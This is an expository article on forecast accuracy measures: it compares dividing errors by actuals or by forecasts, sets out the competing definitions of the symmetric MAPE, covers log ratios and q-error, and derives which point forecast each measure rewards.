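The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), a guide for US agencies that forecast road traffic, prefers to divide by the forecast because the forecast is available when people need to make decisions and the actual value is not. It calls the signed percentage error the "percent difference from forecast" and recommends that agencies publish its 5th and 95th percentiles, so that readers can judge the uncertainty of the next forecast.

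The guide's data include 434 segments of interstates and other limited-access roads. For 90% of them, the difference fell between −27.8% (the 5th percentile) and +10.4% (the 95th). If an agency now forecasts 40,000 vehicles a day on a similar road, it can apply these percentages directly to the forecast and expect between about 28,900 and 44,200, provided that new forecasts are about as good as the old ones. The range also shows that forecasts for these roads tended to be too high.

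An analyst with percentiles of actual-based errors could reach the same range with a little more work. If traffic was 27.8% below the forecast, the forecast was 38.5% above the traffic, and 40,000 divided by 1.385 is again about 28,900. For percentiles, forecast-based errors are therefore just more convenient. They have a greater advantage for averages, because an analyst cannot convert an average of actual-based errors into an average of forecast-based ones.

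A related argument for dividing by the forecast is that people build plans and budgets on it. If a town builds a school for 500 pupils and 400 enrol, the forecast-based error is 20%, which is the share of places left empty. The APE is 25%, which is correct but does not correspond to anything the town can see in the building. Demand Planning Net notes that the forecast was traditionally the baseline because senior managers wanted to know how sales compared with the plan. It accepts this use where the goal is to beat a sales target, but points out that a supply chain gains nothing from sales that exceed the forecast "by a mile".

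Dividing by the forecast is also better for measuring bias, meaning a tendency to forecast too high or too low. Jørgensen, in *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, illustrates this with the product of two dice, which averages 12.25. Someone who always forecasts 12.25 is unbiased, and their mean signed error is zero when the errors are divided by the forecasts. Dividing by the actual products instead gives a mean of about −104%, which would be read as severe over-forecasting. To get a mean of zero that way, the person would always have to forecast about 6, less than half the true average.

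The small products cause this. A roll of two ones gives an error of −1,125% when divided by the actual, while no under-forecast can contribute more than +100% to offset it. A firm that divides by actuals and corrects its forecasts until the mean percentage error reaches zero will therefore forecast too low. Dividing by the forecast avoids this bias only when the errors keep their signs. If the analyst drops the signs, as in the MAPE, dividing by forecasts rewards forecasts above the average in cases like the 50-or-150 example.

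### Software effort estimation

Researchers who study software effort estimation have names for both versions. The magnitude of relative error (MRE) divides by the actual effort, and the magnitude of error relative to the estimate (MER) divides by the estimated effort. The mean MRE (MMRE) is the same as the MAPE. Jørgensen suspects that the unusual name helped isolate software researchers from the wider forecasting literature, where others were already discussing the measure's problems.

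The MMRE has been much more influential than the MER. Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues wrote in *What accuracy statistics really measure* (2001) that almost the entire field relied on it. *Evaluating estimation performance* (2022), an article from the programmers' association ACCU, describes the actual-based and forecast-based errors as perhaps the two most commonly used scores in software estimation, so the MER may have become more widely used since 2001.

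Kitchenham and colleagues preferred to divide by the estimate because a manager with an estimate for a new project needs a range around it, and because statisticians plot a model's errors against its predictions rather than against the actual values. They made the same argument about another popular score, the share of estimates within 25% of the actual value. An estimate counts if it is between 0.75 and 1.25 times the actual value. If the actual value must instead be within 25% of the estimate, the limits become 0.8 and 1.33 times the actual value. An estimate 30% above the actual value fails the first criterion but meets the second.

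Their own data show how the MMRE can favour low estimates. They used three regression methods to predict the effort of 81 projects from the projects' size:

| Method | MMRE | Median ratio of estimate to actual | Estimates within 25% of the actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.697 | 1.045 | 42% |
| Median regression | 0.652 | 1.000 | 42% |
| Regression on logarithms | 0.599 | 0.904 | 37% |

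Among the three methods, those with lower typical estimates had better MMREs. The method with the best MMRE had the fewest estimates within 25% of the actual value, and tests on the absolute errors in hours found no significant difference between the methods. Three methods on one dataset are not much evidence by themselves, but the pattern is expected from the algebra, because the percentage error is capped at 100% for under-estimates and has no limit for over-estimates.

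Simulations can test a measure more directly, because the researcher knows which model is best. The discussion paper *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002) reported that the MMRE "does not select the best model" and called 15 to 25 years of conclusions about prediction models unreliable. The journal version, published under the same title by Foss, Stensrud and colleagues (2003), concluded more cautiously that it does not *always* select the best model. The cautious wording is easier to defend, because a measure that favours low estimates can still pick the right model if the others are much worse.

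In *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl have since defended a limited role for the measure. They find it suitable for evaluating estimates of the *most likely* effort, but not of the median effort. Many software firms never specify which of these they want, so they cannot know whether the MMRE suits their estimates.

Kitchenham and colleagues consider over-estimates less serious than under-estimates in most cases. This favours the MER as a default for software, because it penalises over-estimates less. The MER seems the better choice for describing how far projects stray from their budgets, but using it to decide bonuses seems risky, because the company that rewarded accuracy got padded estimates.

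### What a report must state

A measure's name often doesn't identify its denominator. Gneiting's "relative error" divides by the forecast, while the "magnitude of relative error" used by software researchers divides by the actual value. *Percent Prediction Error* in MASSTIMATE, a software package for estimating animals' body mass, divides by the predicted value. The forecasting library sktime offers both versions in a single function called "mean absolute percentage error", which divides by the actual values unless the user changes the "relative_to" option.

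A report should therefore give the formula, including the denominator, next to the first percentage. If it also gives bias, it should use the same denominator for error and bias, as *Answers to Your Demand Planning and Forecasting Questions* (2015) recommends. The model that always forecasts half the actual has a mean absolute error of 50% of the actual and a bias of +100% of the forecast. Printed side by side, these figures make the bias look twice as large as the error, which is impossible when both have the same denominator.

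If forecasters will be judged on the score, they need to know the denominator before they forecast, because the best forecast to submit depends on it. If it is announced afterwards, the score will partly reflect whether they guessed the denominator correctly.

If a report gives only one version of the average error, readers cannot calculate the other from it. A MAPE of 50% corresponds to a mean forecast-based error of 100% if every forecast was half the actual, but 33.3% if every forecast was one and a half times the actual. Readers can calculate both versions if the individual forecasts and actuals are published.

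## What symmetry means, and the symmetric denominators

Dividing by the actual limits the percentage error of a low forecast to 100%, and dividing by the forecast does the same for a high one. An obvious compromise is a denominator that uses both numbers. The best-known measure of this kind, the "symmetric" MAPE (sMAPE), divides each absolute error by the average of the actual and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|A_t-F_t|}{(A_t+F_t)/2}$$

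The name "symmetric MAPE" implies that the ordinary MAPE is asymmetric. Forecasters have called it asymmetric in three senses, but only two of them are correct. The statistician Rob Hyndman traced the dispute in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, and found mistakes in much of the literature, including his own work.

### Three senses of asymmetry

Swapping the actual and the forecast changes the APE. Makridakis (1993), in *Accuracy measures*, compared two forecasts that each miss by 50 units. A forecast of 100 for an actual of 150 has an APE of 33.3%, while a forecast of 150 for an actual of 100 has an APE of 50%. The sMAPE is 40% in both cases, because it divides the error by the average of the actual and the forecast, which is 125 either way.

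The MAPE is symmetric in the sense that equal errors above and below the same actual give the same APE. If the actual is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an APE of 10%. Makridakis nevertheless claimed that "equal errors above the actual value result in a greater APE" than equal errors below it, which is false for any fixed actual. The two percentages he presented as evidence differ because the actual fell from 150 to 100.

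The sMAPE treats equal misses unequally, as Goodwin and Lawton (1999) pointed out in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*. With an actual of 100, it gives 9.52% for a forecast of 110 and 10.53% for a forecast of 90. The gap widens for larger misses. Forecasts of 150 and 50 score 40% and 66.7%, and forecasts of 190 and 10 score 62.1% and 163.6%. Anne Koehler made the same objection in a 2001 commentary on the M3-competition, a successor to the 1982 competition, without citing Goodwin and Lawton.

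The third sense of symmetry concerns limits on the error. When forecasts cannot be negative, a forecast that is too low has a percentage error of at most 100%, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. Armstrong and Collopy gave this limit as their example when they argued that the MAPE "puts a heavier penalty on forecasts that exceed the actual". But for a given actual, the MAPE penalizes misses of the same size equally, so forecasts of 40 and 160 for an actual of 100 both score 60%. The MAE has a similar one-sided limit, since a forecast of an actual of 100 can be at most 100 units too low but any number of units too high.

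| For positive values | MAPE | sMAPE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score if actual and forecast swap places | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same score for equal misses above and below one actual | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same upper limit for over- and under-forecasts | No | Yes | No |

Armstrong's original complaint, in a 1985 book, was that the MAPE "has a bias favoring estimates that are below the actual values". This claim is about which forecasts score best, and none of the three properties determines whether it is true. The bias arises because the MAPE gives extra weight to periods with small actuals.

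The word "symmetry" still causes confusion. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a comparison of a Google forecasting model with classical methods, found that the MAPE and a scaled measure ranked the methods differently on one kind of series, and attributed this to "MAPE's asymmetry between over- and under-forecasts". But both measures use the same absolute errors, which have no direction, so the difference must come from how they weight those errors.

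### Why a choice is necessary

The MAE gives the same score when the forecast and actual value are swapped, and it scores over-forecasts and under-forecasts of the same size equally, but it depends on the units. A measure that depends only on the ratio $r=F/A$, as every measure in this family does, cannot have both properties without becoming useless.

To see why, take an actual of 100 and a forecast of 50. If equal misses score the same, 50 must score the same as 150. If swapping makes no difference, a forecast of 1.5 times the actual must score the same as one of 1/1.5 times the actual, so 150 scores the same as 66.7. Equal misses then link 66.7 to 133.3, swapping links 133.3 to 75, and the chain continues through 125, 80, 120 and 83.3 towards 100. Unless the score jumps at some point, the forecast of 50 must therefore score the same as a perfect forecast. The same argument works for any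 other forecast between zero and the actual. After $n$ rounds, a forecast that was too low by a fraction $d$ has the same score as one that is too low by

$$\frac{d}{1+nd}$$

which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

So forecasters have to decide which symmetry they need, if any. Hyndman says this "depends entirely on the problem" and that the long argument over symmetry has not been particularly useful, which seems right. If each surplus or missing unit costs a warehouse one dollar, forecasts of 50 and 150 for an actual of 100 are equally expensive, and the sMAPE should not score them differently, at 66.7% and 40%. But suppose a computer has to pick the faster of two programs from their predicted running times. Doubling the prediction for one program has the same effect on the choice as halving the prediction for the other, so it makes sense to score doubling and halving equally. And if a missing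 unit costs a firm three times as much as a surplus one, the firm needs neither symmetry.

### The competing definitions of sMAPE

Armstrong's 1985 book contained the formula under the name "adjusted MAPE". In 1986, Benito Flores proposed a version that gives values half as large. Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE" in 1993 without crediting Armstrong, and put absolute value signs around the sum in the denominator. Makridakis and Michèle Hibon left them out in their 2000 report on the M3-competition. In a 2004 working paper, Chen and Yang took the absolute values of the actual and the forecast separately before adding them.

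Of these details, only Flores's halving makes a difference when all the numbers are positive. The others matter a great deal when a forecast is negative, as the last two columns show for an actual value of 100. The ranges come from Hyndman's account and are converted to percentages.

| Version | Formula (times 100) | Range claimed | True range | Forecast of −50 | Forecast of −150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
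| Armstrong (1985) | $\frac{2\lvert A-F\rvert}{A+F}$ | 0 to 200% | Unlimited in both directions | 600% | −1,000% |
| Flores (1986) | $\frac{\lvert A-F\rvert}{A+F}$ | At most 100% | Unlimited in both directions | 300% | −500% |
| Makridakis (1993) | $\frac{2\lvert A-F\rvert}{\lvert A+F\rvert}$ | – | 0 upwards, no limit | 600% | 1,000% |
| Makridakis and Hibon (2000) | $\frac{2\lvert A-F\rvert}{A+F}$ | −200 to 200% | Unlimited in both directions | 600% | −1,000% |
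| Chen and Yang (2004) | $\frac{2\lvert A-F\rvert}{\lvert A\rvert+\lvert F\rvert}$ | 0 to 200% | 0 to 200% | 200% | 200% |

The M3 data were all positive, but some of the submitted forecasts were negative. Under the formula in the M3 report, a negative forecast of a positive actual always scores above 200% or below −200%, outside the range stated in the report. Negative scores are the worse problem because they lower the average, so a model could improve its sMAPE by forecasting −150 when the actual was 100. It isn't clear how much this affected the competition, since Hyndman could not reproduce the published results with any of the definitions.

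Chen and Yang's version avoids negative scores, and Hyndman considers it the most sensible of them. But when the actual is positive, every forecast of zero or less scores 200%, so forecasts of −1 and −1,000 get the same score.

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) noted that it is odd for an "absolute percentage error" to be able to be negative. They also wrote that the MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily, but Hyndman later said this was the wrong way around. He supposes that he and Koehler were thinking of a forecast that is too high as a positive error, although they had defined the error as actual minus forecast.

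The confusion also appears in software. The *SMAPE* page in the documentation for permetrics, a library of accuracy measures, calls the measure "notorious" for its conflicting definitions and offers four variants. It credits Armstrong's 1985 book with the version that takes separate absolute values, but Hyndman found a different formula there.

The factor of 2 is the detail most likely to mislead a reader with ordinary positive data. If a forecast was too high and scored 15%, it was about 16% above the actual under the usual definition, but about 35% above it under Flores's.

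Opinions differ on whether the sMAPE is worth using. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, surveyed the major measures and concluded that none was superior to all others, but recommended the sMAPE and the mean square error for reporting the results of a single forecasting method. Hyndman sees little point in using the sMAPE except to compare a new method with the published M3 results. He considers even that unnecessary because the original forecasts are available, so anyone can apply another measure to them.

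The argument continued in 2025, when Foresight ran a special feature on the sMAPE. It opened with Hyndman's *Errors on Percentage Errors* (2025) and included a version of the measure that the forecaster Slawek Smyl had modified for series with many zeros. Kolassa is blunter in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (2026), calling the measure "either unnecessary or dangerous", partly because a zero actual gives the maximum score whatever the forecast. The verdict seems fair for demand data. The sMAPE barely differs from the MAPE when errors are small. When they are large, it penalises under-forecasts more heavily than over-forecasts of the same number of units, which few users are likely to have intended.

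### Measures of the ratio alone

The sMAPE is one of several measures that give the same error to a forecast of twice the actual as to a forecast of half the actual. Another divides the absolute error by the larger of the actual and the forecast. The group also includes the absolute log accuracy ratio, which is the absolute value of the natural logarithm of $r$, and the q-error, used by database researchers, which is the larger of $F/A$ and $A/F$.

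For positive values, all four depend only on $L=|\ln r|$. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and the logarithm of one half is −0.693, so dropping the sign leaves the size of the miss as a multiple and discards its direction. If the forecast was too high, $r=e^{L}$, and the symmetric APE (sAPE) for one period, written as a fraction, becomes

$$\frac{2|A-F|}{A+F}=\frac{2(e^{L}-1)}{e^{L}+1}=2\tanh\left(\frac{L}{2}\right)$$

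where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off at 1. If the forecast was too low, $r=e^{-L}$, and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{L}$ gives the same result. The other two follow directly:

$$\frac{|A-F|}{\max(A,F)}=1-e^{-L} \qquad\qquad \text{q-error}=\max\left(\frac{F}{A},\frac{A}{F}\right)=e^{L}$$

These formulas make the measures' treatment of large misses easy to compare:

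| Forecast too high or too low by a factor of | Absolute log ratio | sAPE | Error divided by the larger of A and F | q-error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 40% | 33.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 66.7% | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 163.6% | 90% | 10 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 196.0% | 99% | 100 |

When a miss grows from tenfold to a hundredfold, the percentage error rises by only 9 points if the larger value is the denominator, and the sAPE rises by 32 points. The log ratio doubles, and the q-error becomes ten times as large.

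The choice of measure can therefore decide which model scores better, even though all four measures rank any two single misses the same way. Suppose one model is off by a factor of 1.5 in each of ten periods, while another is perfect in nine periods and off by a factor of 100 in the tenth. The erratic model has the better sMAPE (19.6% against 40%) and the better average when the larger value is the denominator (9.9% against 33.3%), because both measures have an upper limit, which restricts how much one huge miss can add to the average. The steady model has the better mean log ratio (0.405 against 0.461) and a far better mean q-error (1.5 against 10.9).

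Dividing the absolute error by the larger of the actual and the forecast gives the smaller of the APE and the forecast-based error. The sAPE is the harmonic mean of the two, so it lies between them. In the three-period example (actuals of 100, 50 and 10, forecasts of 110, 40 and 20), the sAPEs are 9.5%, 22.2% and 66.7%. Their average is 32.8%, compared with 43.3% when dividing by the actuals and 28.0% when dividing by the forecasts.

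### The log accuracy ratio

Large misses add more to an average log ratio than small ones do, but they dominate it less than they dominate an average q-error. The log ratio can also keep its sign. A forecast of double the actual and one of half the actual give +0.693 and −0.693, which cancel, whereas their percentage errors differ in size. An analyst can also convert an average back into a multiple. The three-period example has a mean absolute log ratio of 0.337, and $e^{0.337}$ is 1.40, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.4. That is arguably easier to explain to a manager than an sMAPE of 32.8%.

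Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*, makes the most developed case for the log ratio, which is the log of the prediction divided by the actual. Tofallis objects that the MAPE systematically selects models whose predictions are too low. The log ratio suits data whose scatter grows with their level, such as sales that vary by 10% around their average whether the average is 100 or 10,000. In simulations of such data, it was far better than the MAPE for choosing between models.

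The simulations created scatter by multiplying the true values by random factors, and a log ratio should do well on such data. If the logarithms of those factors are normally distributed with constant spread, minimising the squared log ratios is the standard statistical method (maximum likelihood) for fitting the model. The result is good evidence for data of that kind, but weak evidence for series whose scatter stays the same as they grow.

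Tofallis also proved that a model fitted by least squares on the log ratio predicts the geometric mean. The simplest case is a single constant forecast $F$ for several actuals. The sum

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\ln F-\ln A_t)^2$$

is smallest when $\ln F$ equals the average of the $\ln A_t$, which makes $F$ the geometric mean of the actuals. This gives the fitted model a clear interpretation, whereas a model fitted to minimise the MAPE does not predict any simple statistic. A planner who needs the right total should still be careful. For actuals of 50 and 150 the geometric mean is 86.6, so forecasting it twice gives a total of 173 when actual demand was 200.

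Computer scientists who predict programs' running times have taken a similar position. *Application Performance Modeling via Tensor Completion* (2022) rejects the actual-based error for model selection because it favours under-prediction, which can mislead someone choosing a program's settings from the predictions. It uses the means of the absolute and squared log ratios instead. Of the measures it considers, it describes only these two as scoring over- and under-predictions by the same factor equally, although the sMAPE as usually defined does so too. It also shows that the sMAPE and the mean absolute log ratio agree closely when errors are small. For a forecast 10% too high, the sAPE is 9.52% and the log ratio is 0.0953.

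### The q-error in databases

Before a database answers a complicated query, its query optimizer chooses the order and method of the steps, using estimates of how many rows each step will produce. These estimates can be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Researchers usually evaluate them with the q-error, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 10 for an estimate that is ten times too high or too low.

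An unusual advantage of the q-error is its proven link to the cost of a decision. *Preventing bad plans by bounding the impact of cardinality estimation errors* shows that if no q-error exceeds $q$, the chosen plan costs at most $q^4$ times as much as the best one. It also derives a bound on the q-error below which the optimizer is guaranteed to find the best plan. No comparable theorem connects the MAPE with the cost of holding too much stock.

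However, the guarantee is weak for the errors that occur in practice. If the largest q-error is 1.1, the chosen plan's cost is at most 46% above that of the best plan, but a q-error of 2 allows 16 times the best plan's cost, and a q-error of 10 allows 10,000 times. *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?* (2026) notes that empirical studies repeatedly find large improvements in q-error that do not lead to better plans. It also finds that which quantity predicts the loss from a bad plan depends on how large the estimation errors are.

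A ratio also discards size. *Cardinality Estimation in DBMS* (2021), a benchmark study, points out that estimating 1 row when there are 10 has the same q-error as estimating 100 billion when there are a trillion, though the second mistake can affect running time far more. In one of its cases, an estimator failed only on the final, most important step of a query, and the optimizer chose a much slower plan. An average over all the steps would have hidden that failure.

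### A scale from 0 to 100%

Dividing by the larger of the actual and the forecast ensures that forecast accuracy is never negative, whereas it can be with the MAPE. The main argument for this denominator is that executives respond better to accuracy figures than to error figures. Only one respondent to Green and Tashman's survey on denominators chose this option. David Hawitt, a planning manager at a technology company, then wrote to Foresight to support it, in a letter that SAS reprinted. He had found that executives react differently to a forecast accuracy of 60% and a forecast error of 40%, although the two are equivalent. The error figure led to knee-jerk reactions and unrealistic goals, while the accuracy figure led executives to ask how to improve it.

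Mike Gilliland, a forecaster at SAS, uses a pooled version, which adds up the errors and the denominators before dividing:

$$\text{Forecast accuracy}=100\times\left(1-\frac{\sum_{t}|F_t-A_t|}{\sum_{t}\max(F_t,A_t)}\right)$$

If actual and forecast are both zero, Gilliland sets the accuracy to 100%. In the three-period example the errors add up to 30 and the larger values to 180, for an accuracy of 83.3%. Averaging the three periods' accuracies instead gives 73.6%, which is lower because the small third period counts as much as the others. With pooling, the result no longer depends only on the ratios, so two firms that both say they divide by the larger value may be reporting different measures.

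Gilliland admits that the measure has many flaws and recommends it only for reporting to management, with other measures for planning and inventory decisions. A reader of the SAS article pointed out that when actual sales are 50 units, a forecast of 70 has an accuracy of 71.4% and a forecast of 30 has an accuracy of 60%, although both miss by 20 units. Another reader objected that the changing denominator makes products hard to compare. Hawitt's observations about executives are plausible, but they are one manager's experience, and executives should know that the scale makes very large over-forecasts look similar. If actual sales are 100 units, a forecast of 1,000 has an accuracy of 10% and a forecast of 10,000 has an accuracy of 1%, a difference of only nine percentage points that could represent 9,000 more unsold units.

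## Which forecast each measure rewards

A forecast is usually one number, but the forecaster usually considers a range of outcomes possible. A baker might think that tomorrow's sales will be between 80 and 150 loaves, with 95 the most likely. Forecasters call such a range, with a probability for every outcome, a predictive distribution. Asked for a single forecast, the baker could honestly give the distribution's average, its middle value or its most likely value. Which of these has the lowest expected error depends on the error measure.

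### Mean, median and other percentiles

Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean of the predictive distribution. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E\left[(A-F)^2\right]=\text{Var}(A)+\left(E[A]-F\right)^2$$

The variance, Var(A), measures how widely the outcomes spread, and the forecaster cannot change it. The other part is zero when the forecast equals the mean, $E[A]$.

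Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median. Raising the forecast by a small amount adds that amount to the error if the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts it if the outcome is above. Raising it therefore reduces the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the forecast than below it, which is true until the forecast reaches the median.

The same reasoning works for unequal costs. If each missing unit costs a firm three times as much as each surplus unit, raising the forecast lowers the expected cost until the outcome is three times as likely to fall below the forecast as above it. The best forecast is then the 75th percentile. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) advises forecasters to establish what the forecast is for, work out whether the decision needs a mean, a median or some other percentile, pick a measure that rewards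 it, and only then build a model.

### Deriving the best forecast for percentage errors

Gneiting showed that the best forecast under a percentage error is also a median, but of an altered distribution. Let $f(y)$ be the density of the predictive distribution, which is high where outcomes are likely and low where they are unlikely. For positive outcomes, the expected APE, written as a fraction, is

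$$E[\text{APE}]=\int_0^\infty\frac{|y-F|}{y}\,f(y)\,dy=\int_0^\infty|y-F|\,\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

The right-hand side looks like an expected absolute error, except that $f(y)/y$ has taken the place of $f(y)$. These new weights do not add up to 1, so they are not yet a density. Dividing them by their total, $c=\int f(y)/y\,dy$, fixes that:

$$E[\text{APE}]=c\int_0^\infty|y-F|\,g(y)\,dy \qquad\text{with}\qquad g(y)=\frac{f(y)}{c\,y}$$

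Since $c$ does not depend on the forecast, minimising the expected APE means minimising the expected absolute error under $g$, the density proportional to $f(y)/y$. The best forecast is therefore the median of $g$, which is lower than the median of $f$ because $g$ gives more weight to small outcomes. (If outcomes near zero are too likely, $c$ is infinite and so is the expected APE of any positive forecast.)

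*Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) instead attributes the MAPE's preference for biased forecasts to the 100% limit on the error of an under-forecast. But the absolute error also has a one-sided limit, and it still rewards the ordinary median.

When the forecast is the denominator, the weight $1/F$ changes with the forecast, so the same step does not work directly. Gneiting's solution is to rewrite the error:

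$$\frac{|y-F|}{F}=y\left|\frac{1}{y}-\frac{1}{F}\right|$$

This is the absolute error of $1/F$ as a forecast of $1/y$, multiplied by $y$. The best $1/F$ is therefore the median of $1/y$ when each outcome is weighted by $y f(y)$. Taking reciprocals reverses the order of the outcomes but keeps the same middle outcome, so the best $F$ is the median of a density proportional to $y f(y)$. For a shop, half of the expected sales volume comes from periods with sales below this $F$ and half from periods with sales above it.

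Both results are special cases of a more general one. For the error $|1-(A/F)^\beta|$, where $\beta$ is any nonzero number, the best forecast is the median of a density proportional to $y^\beta f(y)$. This error is the APE when $\beta=-1$ and the forecast-based error when $\beta=1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best forecast approaches the ordinary median, which is also the best forecast under the absolute log ratio.

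Squaring the percentage errors changes the best forecast again, to $E[1/A]/E[1/A^2]$ when the actual is the denominator and to $E[A^2]/E[A]$ when the forecast is.

### A fair die

Kolassa and Martin used rolls of a die to warn against choosing methods or rewarding forecasters by their MAPE. The example also makes the derivation easy to check. The mean roll is 3.5. For the APE, rolls of 1 to 6 have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. A roll of 1 accounts for 41% of the total weight, and rolls of 1 and 2 together for 61%, so the weighted median, and so the best forecast, is 2. For the forecast-based error, the weights are 1 to 6. Rolls of 1 to 4 account for 48% of the total and rolls of 1 to 5 for 71%, so the best forecast is 5.

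The sMAPE has no fixed set of weights, because its denominator contains both the forecast and the outcome. Trying the possibilities shows that its best forecast for the die is 4.

| Forecast on every roll | Mean squared error | MAE | Expected APE | Expected forecast-based error | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 51.7% | 91.7% | 59.8% |
| 3.5 | 2.92 | 1.50 | 71.0% | 42.9% | 47.1% |
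| 4 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 81.1% | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 109.7% | 36.7% | 51.6% |

SAS points out that always forecasting 1 or 3 also gives a lower expected APE (59.2% and 60.8%, respectively) than always forecasting 3.5. A forecast of 2 has a much lower MAPE than 3.5, but a shop with such demand that stocked 2 units a day would run short on two days out of three. With squared percentage errors, the best forecast would be even lower, at 1.64.

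### A uniform range

Suppose demand is equally likely to take any value between 10 and 50, so that its mean and median are both 30. For the APE, the density proportional to $1/y$ has half its weight below $F$ when

$$\ln\frac{F}{10}=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{50}{10} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F=\sqrt{10\times 50}\approx 22.4$$

For the forecast-based error, the density is proportional to $y$, and the condition becomes

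$$F^2-10^2=\frac{1}{2}\left(50^2-10^2\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F=\sqrt{1300}\approx 36.1$$

Forecasting 22.4 instead of 30 lowers the expected APE from 44.1% to 38.2%. Forecasting 36.1 lowers the expected forecast-based error from 33.3% to 30.3%. The sMAPE rewards a forecast of about 30.5, so for this distribution it is nearly neutral. (The forecast with the smallest *maximum* APE, 16.7, is lower than any of these because it ignores probabilities.)

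This distribution is symmetric, so the bias does not require skewed demand. The value 22.4 is its 31st percentile, which would be the right amount to stock if each surplus unit cost the firm about 2.2 times as much as each missing one. A retailer that loses more from each missing unit than from each surplus one should stock more than the median demand.

### A lognormal distribution

Many business quantities have a long upper tail, with a few very high values. A common model for them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying its density by $y^\beta$ and rescaling moves the mean of the logarithm from $\mu$ to $\mu+\beta\sigma^2$ without changing the spread. The best forecasts follow at once:

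| Measure | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| APE | $\exp(\mu-\sigma^2)$ |
| Absolute error | $\exp(\mu)$, the median |
| Squared error | $\exp(\mu+\sigma^2/2)$, the mean |
| Forecast-based error | $\exp(\mu+\sigma^2)$ |

The best forecast under the APE is also the mode, the point where the density is highest. In an illustration by Rostami-Tabar where the forecaster knows the true distribution, the mean is about 4.5, the median about 2.5 and the best forecast for the MAPE about 1. The sMAPE and the other measures that depend only on the size of $\ln r$ reward the median here, because the logarithm of the outcome is symmetric around $\mu$.

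The size of the bias depends heavily on how uncertain the outcome is:

| σ | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Best forecast for the APE, relative to the mean | Expected APE when forecasting the mean | Expected APE of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | −1.5% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | −5.8% | 16.6% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 53% | −31% | 50.5% | 38.3% |
| 1 | 131% | −78% | 197% | 68.3% |

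An electricity company that can predict national demand to within a few percent can mostly ignore MAPE's bias toward low forecasts. Demand for an individual product in one shop varies more, and a standard deviation of half the mean is not unusual. With that much variation, a forecaster can cut the expected absolute percentage error by about a quarter by forecasting 31% below average demand.

### A simulation with a well-informed loser

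In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, the informed statistician always reported the mean, which only squared error rewards among these measures. This mismatch between forecast and measure also explains why she lost to the constant pessimist on the APE and to the constant optimist on the forecast-based error. The pessimist even beat her narrowly on absolute error.

Gneiting added a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knew no more than the statistician but reported the best number for each measure:

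| Measure | Statistician | Better of the two constant forecasters | Mr. Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.07 | 7.61 (pessimist) | 5.07 |
| Absolute error | 0.97 | 0.96 (pessimist) | 0.86 |
| Forecast-based error | 97% | 87% (optimist) | 75% |
| APE | 25.8 million % | 1.4 million % (pessimist) | 100% |

Mr. Bayes forecast 0.455 times the asset's expected value for absolute error and 2.366 times for the forecast-based error. He forecast one ten-billionth every day for the APE, because the asset's value was so often close to zero that a lower positive forecast always had a lower expected APE. That forecast had by far the lowest APE but would be useless to an investor.

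Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which measure will apply or which quantity to report, such as the mean or the median. An evaluator who asks for a quantity must then use a measure that rewards it. The US Census Bureau did not meet this condition when it planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including the RMSE and the MAPE. Gneiting notes that no set of estimates can be designed to minimise both. In a competition with several such measures, he would let participants submit a separate forecast for each.

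An organisation that wants the mean does not have to give up comparisons across scales. Gneiting discusses a measure from research on financial volatility, known as QLIKE:

$$\frac{A}{F}-\ln\frac{A}{F}-1$$

Like the percentage errors, QLIKE depends only on the ratio of actual to forecast and is zero for a perfect forecast, but the forecast that minimises its expected value is the mean. A forecast of half the actual scores 0.307 and a forecast of double the actual scores 0.193. These numbers would mean little to most managers, so QLIKE is better suited to choosing models than to reporting their accuracy.

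### Forecasts that do not add up

Companies often need forecasts at several levels, such as for individual shops and for the warehouse that supplies them. Planners usually want the shop forecasts to add up to the warehouse forecast. Kolassa (2022) shows in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* that making the forecasts add up conflicts with minimising the MAPE.

In his example, two series each have a mean of 2 and follow a gamma distribution, which is skewed towards high values. The best forecast of each for the APE is 0.693, so the two add up to 1.386. The best forecast for their total depends on how the series move together:

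| Measure | Best forecasts of the two parts, added up | Best forecast of the total, uncorrelated parts | Correlation of 0.78 | Correlation of −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| APE | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

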